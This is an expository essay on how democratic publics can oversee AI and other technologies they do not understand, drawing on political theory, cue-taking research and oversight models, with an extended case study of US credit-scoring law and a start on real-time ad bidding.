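# Democratic oversight of AI when deployment outpaces public comprehension

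## How a public can oversee what it does not understand

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that legislatures, courts, regulators, journalists and voters try to scrutinize AI systems and hold the companies and public agencies that run them to account. Citizens in a democracy formally have the final say on the rules, but most of them could not explain how the systems work, and few have much reason to learn.

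Limited public knowledge is not peculiar to AI. In the 1990s the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter reviewed 3,700 survey questions, dating back to the 1930s, that tested what Americans knew about politics. On average, 41 percent of respondents correctly answered questions that required surface knowledge, and 16 percent those that required deep knowledge, according to Ross (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*. Public agencies have adopted AI anyway. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that around 2021, 64 civilian bodies of the US federal government used 157 AI or machine-learning tools, and about 60 American police forces had adopted the same crime-prediction program.

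Whether a public can oversee AI it does not understand depends on what oversight requires. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or electorate, to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats these as a sequence of information, debate and consequences. The order matters because a forum that gets no information has nothing to debate. In these terms, oversight is the power to get information about a system, question those responsible for it, and impose consequences. A company that publishes long safety reports but takes no questions has met only the first of these requirements.

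The definition does not require the forum to understand the technology. A coroner who cannot calculate the load on a girder can still establish that a bridge fell because the contractor skipped an inspection.

Comprehension is a grasp of how a system works and what it does. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or press their representatives. It also differs from worry, since a person can tell a pollster that AI is frightening and then vote on the price of food. An issue can become salient without the public understanding it much better, as Europe did in Britain. In March 2014, only 13 percent of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election, according to a YouGov poll cited in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021). Within a few years, membership of the European Union was the defining issue in the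 country, though voters had not become experts in technical matters such as customs law. Politicians and business groups protested that the withdrawal treaty needed detailed technical work out of public view, but they could not make the subject private again.

### The quarrel over popular competence

The American journalist Walter Lippmann gave a bleak account of the ordinary citizen in *The Phantom Public* (1925). In a passage that Ross quotes, he likened the private citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row" who cannot stay awake. Lippmann still gave the public a small role. He argued that outsiders cannot judge a policy's merits, so they should step in only when insiders' quarrels turn into a crisis, and then only to back the people in charge or remove them. Even for that choice, they would have to rely on coarse signs, such as whether one side refuses to let anyone examine its claims.

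The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of the diagnosis and answered it in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). For Dewey, a public forms when people feel the consequences of dealings in which they had no part and want someone to control those consequences. He compared these people to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches. The shoemaker knows how to fix it, but has to learn from the wearer that it hurts. Experts who are cut off from the public will likewise end up looking after their own interests. Dewey recognized that modern consequences are so large and indirect that the people who suffer them may never find one another. For example, two applicants rejected by the same software for the same bad reason have no occasion to meet.

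In Lippmann's account, the public watches how insiders behave, while in Dewey's it reports the harms it experiences. Neither role requires the public to understand the workings of what it oversees, though Dewey hoped for far better public inquiry than Lippmann thought possible.

A more ambitious proposal would take the decision away from the public altogether. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, called this guardianship, after Plato's rulers, and tested it on the hardest case he could find in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Nuclear strategy was secret, technical and deadly, and Dahl conceded that Americans had in practice left it to guardians, but he denied that they were right to do so. Choices about nuclear weapons depend on how much risk to accept and for whose sake, and a physicist has no special authority on that question. Expertise is also narrow, so someone who understands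 warheads may know nothing about the adversary's leaders. And taking advice differs from surrendering control, since a patient who follows a doctor's orders can still change doctors. The comparison is useful, but a patient also needs some way of telling when to change doctors.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, favours giving more political power to people who know more. The argument in *Against Democracy* (2016) rests on the fact that voters exercise power over other people. A defendant has a right not to face a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan holds that citizens likewise have a right to have high-stakes decisions made for them competently and in good faith. He thinks electorates mostly fail that test, and that if "epistocracy", meaning rule by those who know, would do better, it would be more justified than democracy. The schemes he considers include extra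 votes for people who pass an exam, and a statistical estimate of how the whole public would vote if it knew the facts.

The main reply predates the book. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to command, since the people commanded need a justification they can accept. Estlund also worried that any group selected by examination may share biases the examination does not detect, and that these may do more harm than the group's knowledge does good. Brennan's statistical estimate is partly meant to address this worry, because it can correct for income, race and sex. But someone must still write the questions and choose the corrections, and the people with the lowest scores are badly placed to check that work. The worry has some support in the United States, where studies cited by Ross suggest that government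 already responds mostly to the preferences of wealthier and white constituents.

Estlund's point about entitlement reappears in Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which separates two questions that engineers tend to merge: whether a system performs well, and what gives someone the right to set its objectives. Social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organize, yet still faced a revolt over who had authorized them to set the rules of speech. Abiri argues that stable published principles, a short letter of reasons when a decision weighs heavily on someone, and a second look by an impartial reviewer can substitute for a full explanation of every output. These, like audit scores and electricity bills, are proxies, visible signs by which people judge a system they cannot inspect.

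### Borrowing someone else's judgment

The most encouraging evidence that uninformed voters can choose well comes from a California vote on car insurance. In November 1988, after premiums had risen fast and the legislature had deadlocked, Californians voted on five competing insurance measures. The campaigns spent more than $80 million. Insurers backed Proposition 104, which would have brought in no-fault insurance, and Proposition 106, which would have capped lawyers' fees. Trial lawyers backed Proposition 100. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103, which promised discounts for good drivers and a ban on pricing by neighborhood. Party labels did not help voters tell the measures apart, and insurers funded some of their campaigning through groups that looked like consumer organizations.

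Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, asked voters leaving the polls which of five ballot measures would enact which policies and where the insurance industry stood. Voters who knew little about the measures' contents but knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. The two groups' votes differed by less than one percentage point on Proposition 103 and by no more than about two and a half points on any of the five measures. Voters who knew neither the contents nor the industry's position differed from the well informed by 49 points on Proposition 103 and by 8 to 35 points on the other four.

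A voter using this kind of information shortcut infers a measure's likely effect from one fact instead of studying a long legal text. The voter might think, "the insurers hate this one, and what they lose I probably gain." Californians passed Proposition 103 and rejected its rivals despite what the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* described as lopsided spending of more than $60 million.

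The result is a little less clear than its reputation suggests. The scoring gave people credit for some answers they had left blank. With stricter scoring of the same data, the gap between well-informed voters and those who knew only the insurers' position grows to between 3 and 8 points, while the gap for voters with neither kind of knowledge is between 11 and 36. Voters who knew only the insurers' position therefore still voted more like the well informed than voters who knew neither. A more serious problem is that the well-informed group also knew where the insurers stood. Voters who knew the contents but not the industry's position voted noticeably differently from both groups. The close match may therefore show that two groups followed the same cue, which is a weaker finding than that the cue can substitute for knowledge.

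In a 1998 book, Lupia and fellow political scientist Mathew McCubbins worked out when people should believe a cue. Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, presents their answer as a game. A voter must choose between two options, and a speaker, who may lie, calls one of them better or worse. The voter assigns a probability c to the speaker sharing the voter's interests and a probability k to the speaker knowing which option is better. A speaker who knows tells the truth if their interests align and lies if they conflict.

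In the simplest case, the voter starts with even odds, has as much to gain as to lose, and is sure that the speaker knows (k = 1). If the speaker says "better", the voter should believe it with probability c. The advice is worth following at c = 0.7 but useless at c = 0.5, where truth and lies are equally likely. The general theorem is that a voter can learn from the speaker's words only if c is above one half and k is above zero.

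Both numbers are the voter's beliefs, and they can be wrong. A skilled impostor can persuade a voter just by seeming knowledgeable and friendly, but the voter will choose well only if that impression is correct.

Institutions can give voters reason to trust a speaker who does not share their interests. If the penalty for lying exceeds what the speaker could gain, even an opponent tells the truth. Checks can also make a speaker's statements more reliable. Let c be the chance that the speaker's own statement is true, and v the chance that a check replaces it with the true one. The voter then hears the truth with probability v + (1 − v)c. A voter should not trust an unchecked speaker with c = 0.3, but an even chance of a check (v = 0.5) raises the probability to 0.65, high enough for the voter to use what the speaker says. A cost of speaking can also help, because a group that spends heavily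 on a campaign reveals how much it has at stake.

Lupia and McCubbins tested this in experiments. In the laboratory, subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, with advice from someone whose knowledge and motives depended on hidden rolls of a die. In a telephone experiment with 1,464 respondents, some were told that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons. The host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they agreed with him. Sharing his ideology mattered only to the extent that it indicated those two things.

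The model fits AI companies well. The firm that trained a system usually knows more about it than any outsider does, so k is high, but the firm's interests only partly overlap with the public's. The public therefore has reason to trust the firm's claims about its own product only about as far as penalties and checks back them up.

*The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, complicates this optimism. It reports a survey of 1,002 San Diego voters on election day in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities draw half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like those who knew its basic provisions, as Lupia would predict. But the survey also asked voters what energy policy they wanted, and neither group voted in line with its own preferences more often than voters who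 knew nothing. Most people, informed or not, voted for what they had said they wanted. Those who didn't mainly favored renewable energy but voted no, apparently as a defense against complexity. The sample was unusually educated (72 percent of those over 25 had a degree, against 35 percent in the city), so its "uninformed" voters may have had other resources. Even so, the finding is awkward for Lupia, because knowing the utilities' position did not help people vote their preferences, and for Brennan, because an examination on the facts would have done little to select voters who did.

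Cues can also become less informative. Ross argues that party labels and endorsements in the United States now signal identity more than they summarize policy, and proposes that suitably regulated language models could give voters better shortcuts. The Lupia and McCubbins conditions apply to that proposal too, especially when a voter asks a company's chatbot how the government should regulate that company. Lupia (1991) showed in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* that, without credible cues, rational voters can choose the outcome they like least, and well-funded interests can steer them toward it.

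### Patrols and alarms

Except for an occasional ballot measure, voters rely on legislators, who rely on agencies, and scholars have long disagreed about whether this delegation leaves any democratic control. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that officials will use their superior knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegating power means giving up control of it. The other points to the amount of legislative oversight and assumes that it is enough.

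McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that critics who accused Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise the executive were looking for the wrong activity. In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their agents routinely inspect a sample of what agencies do, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and organized groups examine decisions, lodge complaints and seek a remedy from an agency, a court or Congress itself, then wait for complaints to come in.

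A legislator seeking reelection has good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols use up staff time, much of it on conduct that bothers nobody. Alarms shift the work of watching to the people with the most at stake, and a legislator who answers one earns a constituent's gratitude. Alarms can also come from anywhere, including places outside a patrol's sample. They require little comprehension, because the complainant knows the injury and the legislator needs to know only that somebody credible is complaining.

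Congress actively monitors the executive more than the fire-alarm account of oversight might suggest. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. Congress may be weaker at responding to alarms. Hall and Miler (2008) accept that injured interests will raise an alarm, but point out that scholars know much less about when an individual legislator decides to act on it.

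Someone must first raise the alarm. To do that, the victim must notice a loss, recognize that it came from a decision and not bad luck, trace the decision to a particular system or firm, and know or find somebody with the power to act. A smoking factory meets these conditions. Software that ranks job applicants may meet none of them. A rejected applicant sees a short email but not the other applicants, and could detect a bias against people over fifty only by comparing thousands of cases. Abiri distinguishes two obstacles that make tracing harder. Some systems are too statistically complex for even specialists to explain, and others cannot be explained because their owners keep the workings secret. Few people raise an alarm when harm is spread thinly across millions, and an alarm comes too late when harm is sudden and irreversible.

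The same design favors the groups best organized to complain, such as a trade association whose legal department can spot an unwelcome rule in a day.

### Quiet politics and bad timing

That advantage is the first serious reason for doubt. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) summarizes the finding of a book on takeover rules in Europe and Japan: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When few people care about an issue, officials need companies' expertise, legislators have no incentive to learn the subject, and managers can write much of the rulebook. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. When the public starts paying attention, business becomes one voice among many, and politicians who want to win the next election may prefer to be seen opposing it.

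Executive pay in Switzerland was a matter for boards and shareholders until the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and revelations about what managers had earned made it a public grievance. Campaigners launched a popular initiative on the issue in 2006, and 67.9 percent of voters approved it in March 2013 despite opposition from business. The shift took twelve years and required a scandal that anyone could understand.

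Business can still win when an issue is noisy, however. Swiss business associations defeated an inheritance tax by warning of lost investment. German banks persuaded other firms and unions that credit for small companies was at risk, then campaigned loudly and got looser European capital requirements. Morgan and Ibsen, who give both examples, conclude that no issue is quiet or noisy by nature, although more technical issues are less likely to become noisy. Culpepper partly disagrees, arguing that some subjects, such as immigration and income tax, are characteristically salient. If that is right, a campaigner on AI would do better to tie it to one of those subjects than to wait for AI to become as salient as they are.

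*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) revisited the book's argument ten years later, after populist parties had made politics louder almost everywhere, and found that quiet politics persisted. Ireland kept its bargains with American technology firms through a financial crisis and years of austerity. Viktor Orbán's Hungary punished foreign banks in public while looking after foreign car makers in private. Expert committees still tilted decisions towards business, because firms appoint many of the members and nobody challenges the tilt on issues of low salience. The paper also made explicit an assumption of the original theory, that salience can discipline politicians only when people see roughly the same news. If half the country reads about a scandal and the other half never hears of it, politicians receive a weak signal, however angry the first half may be.

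The second reason for doubt is a problem of timing that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, society could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The standard example is the car. Nobody in 1900 could have regulated it with suburbs and smog in mind, and by 1970 people could not easily do without it. Fire alarms don't solve this problem, because they ring after harm has occurred, when the technology is already hard to change.

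Collingridge argued that since foresight fails, decision-makers should prefer options they can reverse and keep looking for errors after they choose. The Knight Institute essay *Democratic Regulation* similarly predicts that the democracies that prevail will do so by muddling through. It also raises a difficulty that reversibility does not solve. AI systems can shape what people want and what seems normal to them, and so may change the standard by which the public later judges those systems.

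### Two ways to lose control

When a public relies on others for oversight, those overseers can fail it in two ways. In regulatory capture, a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the industry instead of the public. For example, an aviation inspector may go easy on an airline where he hopes to work. In technocratic capture, decisions about values pass to experts whom voters cannot hold accountable. This can happen without any industry influence, even when the experts are honest. A central bank makes such a decision when it chooses how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation.

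The difference matters in practice because the usual remedies conflict. Insulating an agency from lobbyists tends to insulate it from voters too, while giving elected politicians more control over its decisions gives lobbyists a way to influence them again. Culpepper's expert committees show that both failures can occur together, when specialists paid by industry settle a question of values that voters have never noticed. Telling the two failures apart in AI policy requires evidence about who drafted what and who had to listen.

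Systems as unlike as a credit score and a frontier AI model can be compared on four points:

- What signal did the public have? It may have been a felt harm, a proxy such as a refusal letter, a trusted group's endorsement, or nothing. A signal that people can read without understanding the system counts for more than a disclosure that only specialists can use.
- Who watched on the public's behalf? Journalists, auditors, regulators, courts and campaign groups can all act as intermediaries. Their knowledge, their interests and the penalties they face for being wrong decide how far the public should believe them.
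- Who could compel change? Many bodies can publish a finding. Far fewer can fine a company, halt a program or order repayment.
- How long did change take? The interval that matters runs from the day a system came into use to the day somebody had to alter it, because people go on bearing the harm in between.

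## Credit scoring: rights to notice and correction since 1970

American consumer credit has the longest record on these four points. Congress gave borrowers rights against lenders' secret files in 1970, when statistical credit scoring was still spreading, and those rights have remained in force through several changes in technology.

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial scoring system in 1958 for a finance company in St. Louis, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Until then, loan officers had judged each application from experience. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers scored applicants by formula.

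### How lenders build a score

Three national agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect payment histories from more than 30,000 sources, mostly lenders. In 2007 each held files on about 225 million people. To build a score, a developer takes the records of a large sample of people on one date and checks how those people have handled their accounts 18 to 24 months later. The developer typically labels people "bad" if they have fallen 90 days behind on an account and "good" if they have paid on time, and usually discards the cases in between.

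The developer then searches the earlier records for characteristics that separate the good from the bad, such as the share of a card limit in use, and cuts each characteristic into ranges (below 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, above 90 percent). A statistical method called logistic regression gives each range a weight. If p is the chance that a person repays, the model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

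Each x equals 1 if the person falls in a particular range and 0 otherwise, and each b is the weight of that range. The developer converts the weights into points, and a person's score is the sum of the points for their ranges. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds of repayment by the same amount. If 20 points double the odds, a person with 240 points has four times the odds of a person with 200.

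A typical credit scoring model uses eight to fifteen characteristics. The best-known score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. Its developer, Fair Isaac, attributes about 35 percent of the score's predictive accuracy to payment history, 30 percent to debts, 15 percent to the length of the credit history, and 10 percent each to the types of credit used and to new borrowing. Lenders use scores to decide whom to accept, what interest to charge and whom to mail offers.

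No borrower could calculate a personal score from those percentages, because developers keep the points secret and publish only general descriptions. Many also build separate scorecards for different kinds of borrower, such as people with few accounts or people with a serious default, so the same late payment can lower one person's score more than another's. Credit files also differ between agencies, because no law requires lenders to report to any of them. The Federal Reserve Board pointed out that loan officers' decisions had also been opaque, and less consistent, so an applicant in 1955 had no better idea why a bank refused a loan.

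### Congress acts on files and refusals

In the late 1960s, Congress was concerned about personal files, not scoring formulas. Credit bureaus, and the investigators who worked for insurers and employers, kept files on millions of people. Some files included neighbors' gossip about drinking or marital trouble, and bureaus' contracts often barred lenders from telling applicants what their reports contained. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, introduced a bill in 1969 and held hearings that May on the harm that wrong or irrelevant entries could do to people who had no way to find them.

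The Fair Credit Reporting Act followed in October 1970. A lender that refused someone because of a credit report had to tell the person so and name the agency that supplied it, and the agency had to investigate any entry the person disputed. In return, the act shielded agencies from most defamation suits over what people learned from these disclosures, unless the agency had acted with malice or intent to injure. It also entitled people only to the "nature and substance" of their files, not to a copy.

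The next grievance took even less technical knowledge to understand. In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance, set up by Congress, heard evidence that lenders discounted wives' earnings and made women reapply for credit when they married. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave applicants a right to learn the specific reasons for a refusal. The amendments took effect in March 1977, 19 years after Fair and Isaac's first system.

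Brandt and Shay, in *Consumers’ Perceptions of Discriminatory Treatment and Credit Availability*, described the act as both a consumer protection statute and a civil rights statute. It protected consumers by giving each refused applicant reasons, and as a civil rights law it came with an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that hurt a protected group even if nobody had intended harm. The right to reasons was fire-alarm oversight, since it relied on refused borrowers to complain. Regulators also patrolled by checking banks' compliance, and Federal Reserve examiners found some banks that sent refusal letters late or gave no specific reasons.

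Borrowers waited much longer to see the score itself. In 1996 Congress gave people a right to all the information in their files except scores. A 2003 law entitled everyone to a free report each year from each national agency, and let people buy their scores. Refused applicants began receiving the credit score a lender had used against them, free of charge, only after the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010. The Federal Reserve Board's model refusal letters included the score from August 2011, 53 years after the first commercial scoring system.

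By then a growing number of people received no refusal letter, because lenders who could price by risk often accepted weak applicants at higher interest rates and generally owed them no notice. According to the Federal Register (2010), a Senate committee had worried that this made the refusal notice obsolete in some circumstances. In 2003 Congress called for a separate notice to people who got worse terms, but regulators took more than six years just to publish the rule.

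### From scorecard to letter

Lawyers call the refusal letter an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, specifies what the notice must contain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, now writes that regulation and publishes an official commentary on it.

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if it would puzzle the applicant. Saying that the lender consulted a credit report is not enough. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, but according to the commentary,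 more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender may choose the reasons by finding the characteristics on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. It can use the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 200, and the applicant scores 148.

| Characteristic and applicant's situation | Applicant's points | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
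|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use: 92 percent | 15 | 38 | 23 | 45 | 30 |
| Late payments in two years: one | 25 | 40 | 15 | 58 | 33 |
| Age of oldest account: two years | 20 | 32 | 12 | 36 | 16 |
| Recent applications for credit: four | 22 | 31 | 9 | 33 | 11 |
| Time in current job: one year | 26 | 30 | 4 | 40 | 14 |
| Time at current address: eight years | 40 | 32 | none | 33 | none |
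| Total | 148 | 203 | | 245 | |

A lender that compares the applicant with those who barely passed would list card use, late payments, age of oldest account and recent applications in its letter. If it compared the applicant with everyone, late payments would move to the top and time in the current job would replace recent applications. Both letters would comply with the rule, although the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

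Suppose the late payment belongs to a stranger with a similar name. The applicant can now see which part of the file to check, get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry. If a clean record earns 60 points instead of 25, the correction raises the score to 183, which is still too low for approval. Paying the cards down might add 20 points, for a total of 203. The applicant would have to guess at this, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. The commentary even lets the lender write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

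The applicant also doesn't see the points, the pass mark or the averages, so they cannot argue that the penalty for using most of a small credit limit is out of proportion. They cannot compare their case with those of other people the lender refused, either. If a characteristic works against a whole group, every member may receive an accurate letter that doesn't reveal the pattern.

### Checking the files and the formula

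The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested the accuracy of credit files in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. It chose 1,001 consumers to match the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them review 2,968 credit reports for possible errors. Participants then disputed the errors that might affect their credit standing, Fair Isaac rescored the reports, and the researchers compared the reports before and after the disputes.

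Of the participants, 26 percent found at least one potentially material error, 21 percent got a report changed and 13 percent saw their score change, according to the law firm Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy*. Most score changes were small. About one participant in 20 had a score move by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100. The FTC concluded that 5 percent of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance. Applied to 225 million files, that share would be about 11 million people.

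Four out of five participants who filed disputes got some change to their report, so the right to correction clearly has some effect. Ordinary borrowers probably do less well, since they have no associate to help them. The sample may also be unusual, since the research group PERC (2017) puts the FTC's response rate at 3.9 percent, close to the 4.1 percent in its own earlier study. PERC had found potential errors in 19.1 percent of reports, compared with 23.9 percent in the FTC's study, and took the two results as evidence that reports were more accurate than people had believed. Even if that is true, 42 years after Congress created the right to dispute errors, one person in five still had an error that the agencies corrected when asked.

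Complaints have grown since then, and by 2023 the CFPB was receiving more than a million a year about credit reporting, more than about any other subject. The count is a poor measure of the error rate, because one person can complain many times and credit-repair companies encourage complaints in bulk, but it does suggest that borrowers know how to complain.

A credit scoring formula can be unfair even when the borrower's file is accurate, and no borrower could detect that from a letter. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Reserve Board to investigate. The Board's staff obtained 301,536 anonymous credit records and, for the first time, matched such records to Social Security data on race, sex and age. They put scores on a scale from 1 to 100, where 50 is the middle of the population. Asian Americans averaged 54.8, non-Hispanic whites 54.0, Hispanics 38.2 and Black Americans 25.6. People under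 30 averaged 34.3, and those aged 62 or older averaged 68.1.

Controlling for age, sex, marital status and neighborhood characteristics such as income cut the credit score gap between Black and white Americans by more than half, and the gap between Hispanic and white Americans by about three-quarters. Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less often. But at the same score, Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than others, and recent immigrants less often. The scores therefore appear to have understated the reliability of recent immigrants, whose short American credit histories resemble those of young people.

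The staff also tested whether any characteristic predicted default only because it stood in for race. They built their own model, choosing 19 characteristics from 312, and then re-estimated it on people of a single race, where a characteristic that only stood in for race would no longer predict default. Scores hardly changed. They changed more when the staff repeated the test for age, because the length of a credit history partly stands in for the borrower's age. That length also predicts default in its own right, so dropping it would make the model less accurate. In practice, the companies that design scores decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness to the young, which is a question of values.

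The Board had considered auditing the industry's own models but decided that it could not, because an audit requires data on the race of the people in a developer's sample. Federal law generally forbids lenders to ask about race except on mortgage applications, and developers work with records that have no names attached. The restriction on asking about race, which was meant to prevent discrimination, thus made it harder to detect. The Board conceded that its own model could not settle the question for any particular commercial score. In a commentary on the journal version, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, Calvin Bradford argued that the study had further flaws.

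### Machine learning and the retreat of the Bureau

In a scorecard, the points for each answer stay fixed, so the lender can find the largest shortfalls with simple arithmetic. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, with the effect of one depending on the others. The lender then has no list of points to consult and has to estimate which inputs mattered.

In May 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their algorithms. A lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot explain why it refused someone, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). The law firm Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) notes the CFPB's observation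 that law-abiding companies had long used advanced methods and still explained their decisions.

A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form that many lenders copy. A lender could not tick the closest reason on the form if none of those listed was the real one. "Purchasing history", for instance, would probably be too vague if the lender had cut someone's credit line because of particular purchases. Together, the circulars made the lender, rather than the borrower, responsible for understanding the model, and a lender that could not explain its model should not use it to refuse people.

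The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* reports that they were among nearly 70 guidance documents the Bureau revoked that month under new leadership, and that it has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. The Bureau's leaders also tried to lay off most of the staff that spring, which led to a long court fight. In July 2025 Congress cut the Bureau's funding cap by nearly half.

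The withdrawal removed the Bureau's explanation of the duty but left the duty in place. The statute still requires specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires them to match the factors the lender scored, with no exception for complicated models. Borrowers can still sue. A lender that cannot explain its model faces much the same law as in 2022, but a far less active enforcer.

On April 22, 2026, the Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, that removed the effects test and all references to disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that a lender applies to everyone falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient business justification. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The Bureau argues that the words "on the basis of" in the statute do not cover the effects of an action, according to a summary by the accounting firm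 KPMG (2026). The Bureau will also stop using statistical analysis of disparate impact in its own work under the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the statute. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A private plaintiff can therefore still argue that ECOA covers effects, but without the regulation's support. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

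The National Consumer Law Center, which represents consumers' interests, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the Bureau's fair-lending enforcement. The trade news site PYMNTS reports in its headline, *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, that lenders got the text they had backed. That looks like regulatory capture but doesn't prove it. The rule also carried out executive orders from an elected president, so the Bureau was answering to someone voters can remove.

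### Corrected files and private formulas

The credit laws are good evidence that a public can hold companies to account without understanding their technology. Proxmire's colleagues did not need statistics to see that a person should be able to find and dispute a false debt. Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whatever method they used to decide, so the duty has applied in turn to loan officers, scorecards and machine learning. The letter giving those reasons also reaches the right person at the right time, which few disclosures do.

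The same laws did much less to regulate how scores were designed. Bank examiners could review a lender's scoring system, but borrowers never saw the weights, and even the Federal Reserve Board had to build a substitute model when Congress asked it about the fairness of scores. The dispute process treats each complaint as a question about one file, so it can correct a million entries without anyone examining whether the length of a credit history should count for so much.

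The effects test, the part of the scheme that applied to the scoring formula itself, proved easier to remove than the right to reasons. Congress had written the right to reasons into the statute, and any refused applicant can use it. The effects test rested on a contested reading of the act, and an agency could delete it from the regulation without a vote in Congress. Using the test also required data and statisticians that hardly any borrower has. Applicants may notice when a lender fails to send a refusal letter, but they are not told when the government stops looking for patterns across applicants.

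## Online advertising: consent as a substitute for oversight

A bank that refuses a loan in the United States must send the applicant its reasons, but a company that handles someone's data in an advertising auction usually sends that person nothing. At most, the person sees a consent box beforehand. The box is based on a principle American regulators called "notice and choice", under which a company describes what it does with personal data and each person decides whether to accept. If this worked, the public would need few intermediaries, because users would supervise the companies themselves.

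### What happens while a page loads

Websites and apps sell much of their advertising space one view at a time, through a system called real-time bidding. The ICO's *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019), from Britain's data protection regulator, describes the process. When someone opens a page or an app with space to sell:

1. Code on the page reads an identifier. In a browser this is usually a cookie, a small file that a site has stored there, and in an app it is the phone's advertising ID. Neither contains a name, but both stay the same from one visit to the next, so companies can use them to link records.
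2. A company that sells space for the publisher puts the identifier into a "bid request". It adds details such as the IP address, the phone model, the location, the subject of the page and sometimes a label for the type of consumer.
3. An exchange sends the bid request to many companies that buy space for advertisers.
4. Each buyer looks up the identifier in its own records or in those of a data broker. Its software estimates how likely the person is to respond to a particular advertisement, and bids accordingly.
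5. The highest bidder wins and its advertisement appears. All this takes about a tenth of a second.

The more a bid request reveals about a visitor, the more a buyer may pay. Suppose a camping shop earns $20 on each tent it sells. If its software estimates that an unknown visitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of buying a tent after seeing an advertisement, the advertisement is worth at most 0.2 cents to the shop. If the visitor's records include a search for tents and the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000, the advertisement is worth up to 2 cents. Buyers have therefore pressed publishers to share as much as possible, according to FTC staff.

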